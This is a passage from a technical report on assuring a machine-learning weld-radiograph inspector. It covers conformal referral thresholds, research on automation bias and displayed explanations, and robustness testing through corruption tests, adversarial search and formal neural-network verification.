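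Barber and colleagues considered the weaker requirement that coverage hold for every subgroup above a certain size. Requiring 99.5% coverage overall guarantees 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. They proved that, for numerical predictions, no method can do substantially better than this crude solution. By the same reasoning, guaranteeing a 1% miss rate in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all defects would require a 0.1% miss rate overall. The plant would need about 3,000 defective films to demonstrate that overall rate with 95% confidence.

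With enough data, developers can get closer to coverage for individual films by assuming that similar films have similar chances of showing a defect. They then have to defend that assumption as well.

### Partial remedies

**Class-wise calibration** sets a separate threshold for each class. The weld example does this by using only defective films. If the developers had pooled defective and sound films and required 99% coverage overall, the model could have missed every defect, because defects make up only 1% of the films. Class-wise coverage still holds if the defect rate changes, provided that the defects look the same as before.

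**Group-wise calibration** sets a threshold for each X-ray source, workshop or type of flaw. It assumes that films are exchangeable within each group. Limiting the average miss rate to 1% takes at least 99 defective films per group, and 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1% takes at least 299. The plant knows which source produced a film but not which flaw it shows, so it should clear a film only if the score is below the threshold for every type of flaw.

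*Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026), a paper on industrial defect detection, warns that separate thresholds for rare defects give uninformative results. Its method instead controls the average risk over groups of defects and gives severe ones more weight. This is a reasonable compromise when data are scarce, but the average can be good even when the result for one type of defect is poor.

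**Weighting** corrects for a known shift. If portable X-ray sources produced a tenth of the calibration films but will produce half of the new ones, the developers count each portable film five times and each of the others 0.56 times, then set the threshold using the weighted films. This assumes that they know how the mix has changed, and that films that look alike have the same chance of showing a defect in both settings.

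**Risk control** replaces coverage with another measure of harm, such as the share of a flaw's area that the model misses. *Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) applies it to surface defects, and *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) mentions using it to limit the share of lesions missed in 3D scans. Basic conformal risk control limits only the average harm, whereas a related method, risk-controlling prediction sets, limits it with a stated level of confidence. Both need calibration data that resemble the cases in use, and their basic versions need a measure of harm that cannot rise as the system becomes more cautious.

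### Results in medicine, aviation and inspection

Referral worked well in a Dutch breast-screening study that used uncertainty thresholds without conformal prediction. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that the researchers set thresholds on half of 41,469 past examinations and tested them on the other half. The AI decided alone when it was certain, and two radiologists read the rest. The strategy found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read every examination. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result. Because the study used past examinations, it could not show whether radiologists would read as well if they saw only the uncertain cases.

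Referral worked much less well in a small study of lung cancer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, used a model of two-year mortality to decide which patients could be released without review. Of the 123 patients, 28 died within two years. With one threshold for everyone and a correction for the lower death rate in this group, overall coverage met the 90% target, but the system released 39% of the patients who died. Class-wise calibration nearly eliminated these releases by sending almost everyone to review. The calibration sets contained about seven deaths on average, and the method needs at least nine before it can release anyone.

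Two other medical studies tested conformal methods on data from new sources. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI*, moved a skin-lesion model from images taken with specialist equipment to smartphone photographs. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* applied four conformal methods to pancreatic cancer patients from a different study.

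| Study | Result | Share referred |
|---|---|---|
| RSNA, breast screening | Cancer detection about the same as with two radiologists | 61.9% |
| Li and colleagues, one threshold | 91% coverage overall; 39% of patients who died released | 42.5% |
| Li and colleagues, class-wise | 1.7% of patients who died released | 95.6% |
| Shakir and colleagues, original type of image | 90.4% coverage | 67.6% |
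| Shakir and colleagues, smartphone images | 84.2% coverage | 88.5% |
| *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, best method | 85.3% coverage against a 95% target | 0% |

The skin model referred more cases on smartphone images and still had lower coverage. In the pancreatic study, one method reached 84.7% with or without weighting for the shift. The system gave little warning of the problem, because its best method referred nobody.

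A simpler rule can also outperform a conformal one. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) studies automatic checks on passport-style photographs. Class-wise conformal prediction wrongly flagged 3.9% of acceptable photographs and asked for a retake in 10.4% of cases. A simpler rule tuned on the same calibration data wrongly flagged 1.5% and asked for a retake in 7.3%, but it has no comparable guarantee.

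The aviation work is at an earlier stage. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to enlarge the box a vision system draws around a runway, so that the box contains the whole runway in a chosen proportion of cases. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) presents a proof of concept for a monitor that warns test pilots before a manoeuvre becomes unsafe.

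### Whether the guarantee can support a safety claim

Zouzou and colleagues, some of whom work for Airbus, believe conformal prediction is helping to make it possible to certify machine learning in aircraft. Kladny and colleagues worry that the standard guarantee creates an unjustified sense of safety, because it holds for a calibration set of any size and so makes size seem unimportant. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) also describes the standard guarantee as of little use with small calibration sets, but proposes an alternative that applies to a single calibrated system.

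Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, object to using even the stronger kind of guarantee to certify that a system rarely fails. Suppose each trial ends in success or failure. A conformal method predicts a set of outcomes, and a set containing both is always correct but gives no information about how often the system fails. The method can reach its stated confidence by predicting this set often enough. Coppola and Mazo recommend an ordinary binomial confidence interval, which estimates the failure rate directly. They also criticise earlier work for choosing the guaranteed level after seeing the calibration results.

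The weld rule largely avoids these problems. Its developers fix the rank in advance, and when its answer is uninformative, the film goes to the radiographer, which takes time but is safe. Its conformal 95% claim uses the same binomial calculation as an ordinary test, so an assessor who would accept such a test has little reason to reject the claim and no reason to treat it as stronger.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, also question whether coverage guarantees match what decision makers need. A guarantee describes performance over a long run of films, which matters to the plant manager who sets the threshold. It is less useful to a radiographer, who has to decide about a single film.

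*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for automated fact-checking, points out that the mathematical proofs used in formal verification cover every case, but only within an exact specification, while conformal methods give a probability under assumptions such as exchangeability. The weld plant has no such specification, so it has to rely on the statistical claim. The weakest part of that claim is exchangeability, which the developers must support with evidence about welders, materials and X-ray equipment.

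### A referral rule for the weld reader

The plant could set its threshold as follows:

1. Collect 499 defective films from recent production, one per weld, and confirm each defect by another method. At 200 defects a year, this takes two and a half years.
2. Finish training the model and choose the second-lowest score as the threshold before running the model on these films.
3. Clear only films that score below the threshold. Refer all the others, along with any film of poor quality.
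4. Refer every film from a portable source until the plant has 299 confirmed defective films from such sources. Then use the lowest of their scores as a separate threshold.
5. Try the threshold on defective films from later batches. A threshold with a miss rate of 0.4% has only a 30% chance of catching all of 299 new defects, so one miss is no reason to reject it, but several would suggest that the films have changed.
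6. Repeat the calibration whenever the developers retrain the model, because the old scores no longer apply.

With a threshold of 0.012, the radiographer would receive about 1,980 films a year, or eight each working day. If that is too many, the plant needs a better model or a second radiographer. Raising the threshold to the fifth-lowest score would send the radiographer about three fewer films a day, but the plant could no longer claim a 1% miss rate with 95% confidence.

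## Presenting explanations and confidence to the operator

A referral protects the plant only if the radiographer makes the right decision. The on-screen score and map can help the radiographer catch the model's mistakes, but they can also lead the radiographer to repeat them.

### Relying too much or too little

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, define overreliance as accepting a wrong output and underreliance as rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and correcting wrong ones. A common cause of overreliance is automation bias, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes as a tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them.

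The weld model could cause either error. In the earlier example, it flags 1,188 films a year, of which only 198 show a defect. (All the weld numbers in this section are invented.) A radiographer who accepted every flag would send 990 sound welds a year for repair. But because five flags in six are false alarms, the radiographer may start to dismiss flags too quickly after some weeks. If they dismissed 5% of the real defects, about ten defects a year would go on to the ultrasonic inspection, in addition to the two that the model misses. About 1.2 a year would then get past both inspections, six times the plant's limit.

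A human check fails if the person cannot tell when the model is wrong, or can tell but has no time to act, as could happen to a pilot just after touchdown. The radiographer has time, but may see no more in a faint mark than the model does. Adelard expects operators to supervise AI systems and diagnose their faults as they emerge, which takes a different skill from reading films. The law may require a human overseer, but appointing one does not ensure that the person can do this.

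### What happens when the model is wrong

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect people from a faulty model. They asked 457 US clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. Half also saw heatmaps as explanations. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over, and that its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

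The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heatmaps. The heatmaps may have helped somewhat with the biased models, but the difference could easily be chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2 points), and even a 7.2-point benefit would not have offset the 11.3-point loss.

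Experience only partly protects against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
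|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, and a tool that was wrong on 30% of cases would be unusual. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading.

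Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, made that comparison with a commercial tool. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and again with AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. On the AI's 14 false alarms, they correctly passed 39% with AI, compared with 21% unaided. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers urge caution. The sample was small, and every reader did the unaided round first.

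Experienced readers may resist false alarms better than false reassurance. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 scans normal without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 normal in both cases. The weld plant should therefore worry most about the films that the model clears, because any defect the model missed would reach the operator labeled as clear.

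The closest experiment to the weld example predates these. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, asked 70 trainee inspectors to check an automated aid's report on images of a weld with 36 real flaws. The report contained seven planted errors: three misses, two wrong sizes and two false alarms. The trainees accepted about half of these errors on average, and everyone accepted at least one. Those who accepted more of the misses had zoomed in on fewer flaws.

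About 71% of the trainees also changed at least one flaw size that was already correct. They raised the share of flaws detected from 91% to 94% but lowered the share correctly sized from 94% to 86%. They had no previous experience of evaluating such data, so qualified radiographers might do better. Bertović also had no comparison group working without the aid. Even so, the same person can rely too much on a tool in one part of a task and too little in another.

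### Displayed confidence and displayed explanations

The usual remedy is to show people more information about the output, but on average this has achieved little. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

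Relative skill mattered much more. If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. If the AI was better, people tended to make its results worse. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

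In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that showing a model's confidence helped people to follow it more when it was more certain, while explaining single predictions did not. Neither display made the final decisions more accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict and no explanation. Participants' average confidence in their own decisions was 5.7 to 5.8 out of 7 in all three groups, but it was higher when the AI was more certain.

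Other work from 2026 mostly confirms that explanations on their own do little for accuracy:

- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The AI's own accuracy was about 76%, and participants knew this.
- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on the AI, largely on questions that it got wrong.
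- An eye-tracking study of nurse scheduling, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), found that users liked the explanations but looked at them instead of checking the schedule.
- A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding saliency maps took it to 88.5%, a gain that was not statistically significant.

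*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching to the AI's answer by 12%, while displayed confidence only weakly predicted switching.

The clearest success comes from a factory study, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), in which 48 Siemens workers looked for defects in images of electronic products. All of them saw a picture of a faultless product and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100, and some also saw a heatmap. Workers with heatmaps caught 93.0% of defects, compared with 82.0% for the others, and took no longer. The AI alone caught 92.9%, so the heatmaps mainly kept workers from doing worse than the AI.

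Senoner and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions. Heatmaps improved their overall results, but the share of lesions they found stayed at 90.4%. With heatmaps, they followed the AI more often when it was right but overruled it less often when it was wrong.

| Participants | Measure | AI output only | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues | Accuracy with a biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |
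| Factory workers, Senoner and colleagues | Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists, Senoner and colleagues | Wrong AI outputs overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

### Why explanations help in some tasks

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI in hard mazes but not in easy ones, because following an explanation took much less effort than solving a hard maze. Explanations that were easier to read reduced overreliance further, and so did paying people more for right answers.

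This account fits the other experiments fairly well. A factory worker whose heatmap highlights one corner of a circuit board can compare that corner with the reference picture in seconds. A clinician who sees a highlight on a patient's bones still has to work out that the model is wrong, and then make the diagnosis unaided. If checking an explanation takes as much work as the original task, people may just treat the explanation as another reason to agree with the model.

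A map on a flagged weld film should therefore be useful, because the radiographer can zoom in on the marked spot and decide whether it is a pore or dust. A map cannot help with a cleared film, because the radiographer has to search the whole weld to confirm that it has no defect.

People also need to find out when they were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. Participants were told the right answer after each case in only ten of the 74 studies. When participants got explanations without this feedback, people and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they got both explanations and feedback, the combination performed 0.30 standard deviations better, although the 95% interval included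 zero.

This is the most important new finding of 2026, because it suggests that the disappointing average partly reflects short experiments in which participants had no chance to learn. The evidence is still only a correlation, since none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. The weld plant can easily provide feedback on flagged films, because repairs and ultrasonic inspection will often show whether a defect was there.

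### Designing the radiographer's screen

The plant first has to choose how to express confidence. A number such as 0.62 looks precise, and the radiographer will read it as a 62% chance of a defect whether or not anyone has calibrated it. A range, such as 50% to 75%, better reflects how little data supports the estimate but takes longer to interpret. Categories are quick to read but hide differences. If the screen shows only "flagged", a film with a 95% chance of a defect looks the same as one with a 5% chance.

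Suppose that 150 of the 1,188 flagged films have high scores and 130 of those show a defect. Of the remaining 1,038, 68 show a defect, or about one in 15. The screen could sort the films into these two categories and display the defect frequency beside each. The radiographer would then know how likely a flagged film is to show a defect, but might skim the lower category, which contains about a third of the films with defects. A reasonable compromise is to show the category with its frequency and require the same reading procedure for both.

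The plant also has to decide when to show the radiographer the model's answer. Seeing it first saves effort but influences where the radiographer looks. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, when they had to record their own findings before seeing its findings. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* similarly reports that people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt a conflicting recommendation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the same trade-off in earlier work on measures that force people to think before accepting an answer, which reduced reliance on both wrong and right outputs.

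In welds, a missed defect is far worse than a needless repair, so the radiographer should record a judgement before the screen shows the map. The plant can also let the radiographer add defects after seeing the map, but require a second reader to dismiss a flag. At five flagged films a day, the extra time is manageable.

The same principle applies to the cleared films that the radiographer samples. If the plant mixed 5% of the cleared films with the flagged ones and hid the model's answers, the radiographer would read about 2,130 films a year without the false reassurance of knowing which the model had cleared. However, only one film in 11 would show a defect, instead of one in six, and readers miss more as disease becomes rarer, according to the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe in Diagnostic Imaging (2025).

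Another option is to alert the operator when confidence is low. Henry and Forton (2026), in *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions*, say that medical manufacturers may need to display confidence and require users to check the AI's work when confidence falls below a threshold. An alert is useful only if it leads to a specific action, such as taking another radiograph. It also doesn't catch mistakes made with high confidence, and people may take the absence of an alert to mean that the output is correct. More marks on the screen also slow reading. In the study by Taib and colleagues, median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no AI prompts to 34 seconds with four or more.

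### Training and retaining skill

Warnings alone do not train operators well. Bertović told half of the trainees that the aid was almost always correct and the other half that it was not always correct, and the two groups rated its performance about equally. Seeing the aid fail was more clearly associated with how trainees behaved. Those who found their first error early accepted an average of 2.9 of the aid's seven errors, compared with 4.1 for those who found one later. This may be because more careful trainees both found errors sooner and accepted fewer of them, but it is still sensible to show radiographers the model's real mistakes before they start using it.

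AI can also teach people. In the first of two cancer-diagnosis experiments in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who had AI help only during training were later 3.2 percentage points more accurate without it than people who never had it. Help during the task raised accuracy more, by 7.7 points.

Long use of AI may erode operators' own skills. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of them before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. Bertović, writing for Germany's materials research institute, BAM, also lists loss of skills among the risks of automating inspection.

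The weld proposal would cut the number of films the radiographer reads each year from 20,000 to one or two thousand, most of them suspicious. Someone trained under that system would see few ordinary welds and might not recognise an unusual one. The plant could have each radiographer read 20 films a week unaided and compare the answers with confirmed results. This takes staff time, but the plant needs people who can take over if it has to withdraw the model.

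### Testing the person and the system together

Testing the model alone cannot predict how well the radiographer will do with it. Henry and Forton note that manufacturers may have to compare the human–AI team with a person using a similar device without AI. The plant should also test the model alone, because otherwise it could not tell whether the radiographers were making the results worse. Radiographers would read films with and without the AI, in random order and in their usual time.

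The test must include some wrong model outputs. Testers can include sound welds with high scores and maps that highlight harmless marks, and cracked welds with low scores. They should use the model's own past mistakes where they can, since invented ones may be easier to spot. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging, counts automation bias only when the reader's answer matches the AI's wrong suggestion. Testers should report the rate of such matches separately from the share of correct outputs that readers rejected.

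By the earlier formula, showing with 95% confidence that radiographers dismiss less than 1% of flagged defects takes 299 independent decisions without an error. Several radiographers' decisions about the same flaw are not independent, so the test needs many different flaws. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) uses simulated weld radiographs, which are a cheaper source of flaws. It has people read them and separates the variation between flaws, between inspectors and between repeated readings. Simulated radiographs may be easier or harder to read than real ones.

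The plant can continue testing after deployment by adding one known defective film a week to the flagged ones. This raises the share of defects only from 17% to 20%, so it should not make the radiographer much more alert. If the radiographer makes no errors on 50 such films over a year, the plant can claim that they dismiss less than about 6% of real defects. This test is too small to prove the 1% target, but it would reveal a serious decline.

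Assessors should distrust several common kinds of evidence. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases where the AI's advice was correct, a limitation noted in the paper, so it cannot show whether explanations help people catch the AI's errors. Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy falls on the cases the model gets wrong, as happened with the radiologists in the study by Senoner and colleagues. Results from test sets in which half the cases are positive may not apply to work where positive cases are rare.

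Reported trust is especially weak evidence. The trainees who rated Bertović's aid above themselves accepted no more of its errors than the other trainees did. In the work on forced thinking, people performed best with the designs they trusted and liked least. If a supplier reports that operators found the explanations helpful, the assessor should ask how often those operators corrected the model when it was wrong.

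## Testing and proving robustness to changed inputs

A test of the model and the radiographers together covers only the kinds of film it includes. Later films may be darker or grainier, or the plant may buy a new digitiser, the scanner that turns each film into an image. Developers can find out beforehand which of these changes the model tolerates by testing it on altered films and, for some changes, by mathematical proof.

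### Turning the operating domain into a test plan

EASA asks applicants to check a trained model's stability across its whole operating domain, including unusual cases at the edges, and to repeat the check on the version that runs on the final hardware. However, Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about operation into a defined domain for the model. The weld team could start by listing every condition that changes how a film looks, with a range and a required result for each. (All the weld numbers in this section are invented.)

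| Condition | Range | Values to test | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film density | 2.0 to 4.0 | 2.0, 2.5, 3.5, 4.0 | Miss rate of at most 1% at each density |
| Noise (grain) | Up to twice that of a reference film | 1, 1.5 and 2 times | At most 1% at each level |
| Source angle | Up to 10° from perpendicular | 0°, 5°, 10° | At most 1% at each angle |
| Weld type | Four types of joint | All four | At most 1% for each type |
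| Digitiser | Models A and B | Both | At most 1% on each; same decision on 99% of films scanned by both |

Each extra unit of film density cuts the light passing through to a tenth. The plan includes the ends of each range because a model that works at densities of 2.5 and 3.5 may still fail at 4.0. The team should also test films just outside the domain, such as one with a density of 4.2. The correct outcome for such a film is a referral, which requires the system to detect that the film is unfamiliar.

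These values can occur in 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 288 combinations. Showing a 1% miss rate in each would take about 86,000 defective films, or 430 years of the site's production. Software testers often settle for a smaller set in which every pair of values appears together at least once, and 16 combinations are enough for that here.

Pairs matter because two changes that do little harm separately can do a lot together. Suppose the team gets these results:

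| Films | Share of the plant's defective films | Misses in 300 defective films | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal density, digitiser A | 60% | 1 | 0.3% |
| High density, digitiser A | 15% | 2 | 0.7% |
| Normal density, digitiser B | 20% | 2 | 0.7% |
| High density, digitiser B | 5% | 24 | 8.0% |

The model misses about one defect in twelve on dense films from digitiser B, even though its average miss rate, weighted by use, is 0.83% and seems to meet the target. The team would not have found this by changing only the density or only the digitiser. The safety case should report the worst combination alongside the average, and the plant could scan its dense films on digitiser A.

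### Corruption tests and simulation

Even 16 combinations would need nearly 24 years' worth of real defects, so developers also alter the images they have. In a corruption test, they apply a disturbance such as blur, noise or a change in brightness at increasing strengths, and record the strength at which the model stops meeting its requirement. Like other synthetic films, the altered copies add no independent flaws, and the team must check them against real films.

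Software can imitate extra grain or a change in density fairly well, but rotating an image does not imitate a new source angle, because the angle affects which flaws the X-rays record. A thin crack shows clearly only if the beam runs almost parallel to it. To test a new angle, the plant would have to radiograph the same welds again or simulate X-rays passing through a three-dimensional model of each weld.

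EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, on how applicants could meet its objectives for machine learning. The project consortium consisted of Airbus Protect, the verification software company Numalis and the French testing laboratory LNE. The consortium's slides, *EASA AI Days High-Level Conference* (2024), describe a test case involving a model that looks for damage on aircraft. Disturbances such as blur and changes in brightness sharply reduced the model's performance on one class of damage but had less effect on another, a difference that a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

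Robustness to one disturbance is also weak evidence of robustness to another. The MLEAP consortium trained a classifier of clothing photographs with extra copies of the photographs rotated by up to 10°, which made it more stable under small rotations but helped little against noise. For a system that transcribes air traffic control speech, the consortium decided that varying the speed of speech was not enough and that testers needed disturbances more specific to the operating domain.

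### Searching for the worst case

Random disturbances tend to cancel out across an image. An adversarial input is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make the model fail, often by an amount too small to see. The usual way to find one is to repeatedly use the gradient to shift every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score.

Suppose a film of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a z of 2.9, which gives a score of 0.95, and that z has a gradient of 0.001 or −0.001 at every pixel. One grey level out of 255 is a change of 0.0039. Shifting every pixel by one level in the harmful direction lowers z by

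$$1{,}000{,}000\times0.0039\times0.001=3.9$$

The score falls to 0.27. Shifts of the same size in random directions would typically change z by only about 0.004, so an ordinary noise test would not reveal the problem.

Few people have a reason to attack a weld inspection, although a contractor with access to the image files might want to hide bad work. Searching for adversarial cases is useful even without an attacker because it shows how small a change to each film can make the model give a wrong answer. EASA includes adversarial cases in its robustness tests and suggests that developers retrain the model on the ones they find.

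A search that finds no failures does not prove that the model has none. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 60 problems, in some of which the designers hid failures from gradient searches. A simple tool that used a gradient search found none of these failures, while the competition's winner found 45.

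### Carrying bounds through a network

Formal verification can rule out failures across a whole range of inputs, including untested ones. The developer states a property, which is a range of inputs and a condition the output must meet. For example, the property might be "if no pixel in this film changes by more than one grey level, the model still flags it". Software then calculates limits on the values inside the network, layer by layer.

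The method is easiest to follow in a network with two inputs, the darkness of a spot (x₁) and the darkness of the metal around it (x₂). Two neurons, the units that add up weighted inputs, calculate

$$h_1=\max(0,\;2x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2)$$

The output is z = h₁ − h₂, and the network flags the film if z is above zero. On one film, the spot has a darkness of 0.8 and the metal has a darkness of 0.2. This gives z = 1.4 − 1.0 = 0.4, so the network flags the film. The developer wants to know whether the network would still flag it if each darkness changed by up to 0.1.

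The spot's darkness can then range from 0.7 to 0.9, and the metal's from 0.1 to 0.3. This puts h₁ between 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1 and 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, and h₂ between 0.8 and 1.2. Subtracting the highest h₂ from the lowest h₁ gives −0.1, so this simple method cannot prove that the network always flags the film.

The limit of −0.1 is too pessimistic. The lowest h₁ requires a spot with a darkness of 0.7 and the highest h₂ requires 0.9, and the spot cannot have both at once. Better methods keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Both neurons stay positive throughout the range, so

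$$z=(2x_1-x_2)-(x_1+x_2)=x_1-2x_2\;\ge\;0.7-0.6=0.1$$

The property is now "verified", because no change of up to 0.1 can make the network clear the film. If the developer allows changes of up to 0.2, a spot of 0.6 in metal of 0.4 gives a z of −0.2. This single counterexample makes the property "falsified", and anyone can confirm it by running the network on those two values.

In larger networks, many neurons are positive for some inputs in the range and zero for others. The tool can split the problem into two cases for each such neuron, but the number of cases may double with every split. If the tool reaches its time limit before checking every case, it has "timed out" and nobody knows whether the property holds. An assessor should treat this result as neither a pass nor a failure.

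A proof of this kind also does not show whether the original answer was right. If the model misses a crack, a tool may be able to prove that the model would still miss it after any small change to the input.

### From ACAS Xu to networks with millions of weights

ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft, became the standard example for verification. Its original design used lookup tables of about two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace them. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs describing the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible instruction to the drone. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a tool called Reluplex to check ten properties. One was that a network should not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the drone.

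Some of those early checks took days and others never finished. In the 2026 competition, according to Ladner and colleagues, three tools settled all 186 network-property pairs in less than two minutes each. The property held in 139 pairs and failed in 47. This was much easier than verifying an image model, because with only five inputs a single property can cover a large part of the operating domain. A film has a million inputs, so a proof usually covers only small changes to one film. The MLEAP consortium also found that most currently verifiable properties are local in this sense.

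Thirteen tools entered the competition. A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer, lost 150 for each incorrect one, and got nothing for a timeout. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The table shows its results on some of the problem sets.

| Problems | Weights per network | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
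| Remaining life of aircraft parts, sensor data | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits, shear distortion | 342,000 to 855,000 | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, camera movement | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs, pixel changes | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs in 200 classes, pixel changes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers, pixel changes | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
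| VGG-16, a large image network, pixel changes | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size is not the only thing that makes a network hard to verify. The winner solved every problem on a network with 138 million weights but failed on more than a third of the problems for the much smaller vision transformers. For the transformers and the small photographs, the designers had removed images that an older method could easily verify, so the tools might do better on ordinary images.

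Tools can also be wrong. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than any other tool, but the organisers rejected ten of its answers elsewhere in the competition. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample, so a false proof can escape a penalty if nobody finds one. The transformer set also left out images for which its designers could find a counterexample. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence about the tool as well as its result, particularly since the runner-up's developers had an AI programming assistant write it in two months. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

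In an experiment by the MLEAP consortium, the number of proofs fell quickly as the permitted change grew. A model looked for craters in 1,312 images from space, and the brightness of every pixel could vary slightly. When brightness could vary by one level, one method of calculating bounds proved that the model's answer was stable for 1,129 images, and a more precise method proved it for 1,212. At two levels, the figures fell to 72 and 157. The consortium did not know whether this drop reflected a real weakness in the model or a limit of the methods. At least part of it came from the methods, because the more precise one proved over twice as many images stable at two levels on the same model.

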